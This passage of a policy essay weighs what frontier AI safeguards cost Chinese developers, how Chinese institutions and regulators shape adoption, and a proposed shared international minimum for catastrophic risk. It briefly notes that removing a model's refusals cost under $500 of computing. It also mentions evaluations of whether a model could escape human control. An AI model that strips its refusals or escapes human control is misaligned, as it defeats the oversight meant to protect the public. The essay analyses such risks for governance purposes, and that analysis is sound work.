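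That reasoning is less reassuring for a company with a smaller budget. Suppose a set of tests costs a leading American developer 0.2 percent of its budget. A Chinese firm with a tenth of the budget would pay 2 percent, because the price is the same for both. This is a disadvantage, but most companies can still afford 2 percent. Whether the whole argument succeeds depends on the safeguard in question.

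The computing for a hacking evaluation is cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 100 attempts on a simulated network would cost $4,600. Removing the model's refusals first would add little, since doing this to Kimi K2.5 took less than $500 of computing. Experts cost much more. At the $5,000 a day assumed in the earlier hypothetical case, 100 expert-days for each of four flagship models would cost $2 million a year, or 1.9 percent of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Trials with human volunteers would add to this.

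Filters use extra computing on every request. If a filter increases computing needs by 5 percent, a company that serves its users with 2,000 chips needs 100 more. A larger rival needs the same proportion of extra chips but can buy them, while a Chinese company may have to serve fewer people. This chip shortage is a fair reason to use a lighter filter on ordinary requests and save the heavier checks for suspicious ones. It matters little for downloadable models, which run on other people's chips and without the developer's filter.

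| Safeguard | Main cost | Burden on a small developer of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | expert time | noticeable but affordable |
| Filters on its own service | computing for every request | heavier when chips are scarce |
| Protecting the weights | security staff and equipment | mostly ends when it publishes them |
| Filtering the training data | staff time and some lost ability | affordable, as Moonshot showed with K3.1 Pro |
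| Withholding the weights | lost users, investors and outside computing | very heavy |

The argument that a developer cannot afford a safeguard is strongest for the last row. Start-ups publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves, so they lose more by withholding a model than Anthropic, which never planned to publish. They could first try less restrictive measures, such as filtering the training data, publishing a smaller model or releasing the weights in stages. If none of these is enough, the British test of reasonable practicability weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it averts, regardless of the firm's finances, so a poor chemical company may not leave out a safety valve that a rich one has to install.

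Some Chinese companies have also begun to take safety measures that others might call impracticable. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of frontier risks, and that DeepSeek hired an outside party to assess whether V4-Pro could escape human control. DeepSeek is the more useful example because Tencent can clearly pay for a system card. But DeepSeek's assessment covered only one danger, so it does not show that a small company can afford to test for all of them.

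Developers also save money by following others. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. Copying a published test costs much less than inventing one. But every developer still has to run the tests on its own model, because a good result for Claude doesn't show what Kimi can do.

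### Whether Western methods suit Chinese institutions

*The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, an earlier LessWrong post, suggests that the methods that persuade and restrain companies in the West may not work in China, a problem that money would not solve. In a follow-up, *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) adds some support, reporting the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. If so, warnings that start from superintelligence are unlikely to persuade them.

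According to Lee, the American debate is about safety versus speed and focuses on what a model might do, while the main tension in China is between speed and the Communist Party's control over information and social order. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, mostly favor control. The economic planners and the industry ministry push for speed, under a plan for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Researchers who study frontier risks have much less power than either group.

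Companies respond to the agencies that can hurt them. A Chinese developer usually worries more about politically sensitive output, which could jeopardise its business, than about a capability threshold it may reach next year. Copying a Western framework in China could easily produce rules that nobody in the company fears breaking.

China may also enforce its AI rules unevenly. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which tests a Western plan for an AI treaty against Chinese institutions, cites a report that the CAC and the science ministry enforce AI rules through "selective and uneven" campaigns. Regulators who follow shifting political instructions may lack the independence to apply a treaty consistently. This counts against relying on written rules alone, and also against leaving China to its own system, which the same regulators enforce.

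Cultural explanations have weaker support. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) writes that Chinese society relies heavily on shame to enforce good conduct, expects the worst of strangers, and remembers a century of humiliation by foreign powers. If so, a poor grade from an American institute could make a company defensive, while the same grade from CAICT might embarrass it into improving if CAICT named the company. This is plausible, but alkjash moved to the United States at the age of four and says the essay rests on intuitions and anecdotes.

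Chinese readers also seem more open to Western safety arguments than this position implies. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI and found urgent, credible summaries. The pieces conveyed the arguments about dangerous models, but many left out sensitive subjects such as competition with the United States or Party control. The sample included only pieces that discussed these essays, so it can't show how many Chinese readers ignore the subject.

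Climate policy shows that China can adopt a concern that first sounded foreign. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. He cites China's move away from coal, which it has in abundance, as evidence that energy security was not their only motive. He thinks AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. The comparison is limited because clean energy gave China a huge export industry, while withholding a dangerous model has no comparable economic benefit.

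All of this bears much more on how to get Chinese companies to adopt a safeguard than on which safeguard they should adopt. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, while the CAC can delay a service until the company satisfies the regulator. Their methods differ, but both could enforce the same limit, such as a rule that no model may complete more than a fifth of a set of attacks.

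### A shared minimum for catastrophic risk

Under the compromise, the shared standard would cover only a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. China could still require chatbots to uphold socialist values, and Europe could keep its own privacy rules. A company selling in both places would follow both sets of rules but would have to pass the weapons test only once.

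People on both sides have called for something like this. OpenAI's chief scientist wants voluntary slowdowns until companies have established "shared safety bars", according to a column in Jewish World Review. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, says making self-improving AI safe "for all the world" will require international cooperation, as Thorbecke reports in her December column. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh argues that both countries have their own reasons to govern AI more strictly.

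The compromise addresses the stronger part of the sovereignty argument, because each country keeps its own law on everything that stays inside its borders. It also answers part of the complaint about cost, since running a short list of tests costs less than doing everything Anthropic does. But rivals who distrust each other may agree only on a very low minimum, which companies may then treat as all they have to do. Trump and Xi's undefined "guardrails" are an early example of how little such an agreement can contain.

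The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Xi wants AI to stay under "human control", and Lee asks whose control he means. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. One of his examples was a convincing fake video of a senior leader, which he warned could set off unrest. If the shared list of catastrophes included that danger, democracies would be helping to enforce Chinese censorship. But Beijing already has strong national rules on fake videos, so it loses little by leaving them off the list.

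It is uncertain whether the minimum would find support in China. SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted safety disclosures, also surveyed 102 Chinese texts and found that scientists and officials differ sharply. The survey can't show whose view will prevail, since one article by a minister may matter more than dozens by professors. Lee's account suggests that the professors are at a disadvantage on frontier risk. To address the dangers he listed, Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, but not slower development.

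But officials do not all agree. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger warning about existential risk in a Chinese publication of such standing, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article did not call for slowing down, but it fits a trend that Carnegie Endowment (2025) noticed the year before, when China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need to coordinate with other countries.

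Scientists' opinions can also become policy later. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" outside the leadership helps inspire and shape what the government does. The division in the 102 texts could therefore be a lasting disagreement or an early stage of a change, and a single survey can't show which. Repeating the survey after the next governance framework would help, especially if more officials had started writing about weapons and hacking in the scientists' terms.

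Companies that want to meet a shared minimum do not have to wait for officials to agree, as Tencent's system card shows, and neither do the people who would write the tests. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen informal dialogues since 2023, some with officials attending in a private capacity. These groups could agree on a common hacking test and a common way to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, but a company that disliked its results could ignore them until a regulator made the tests compulsory.
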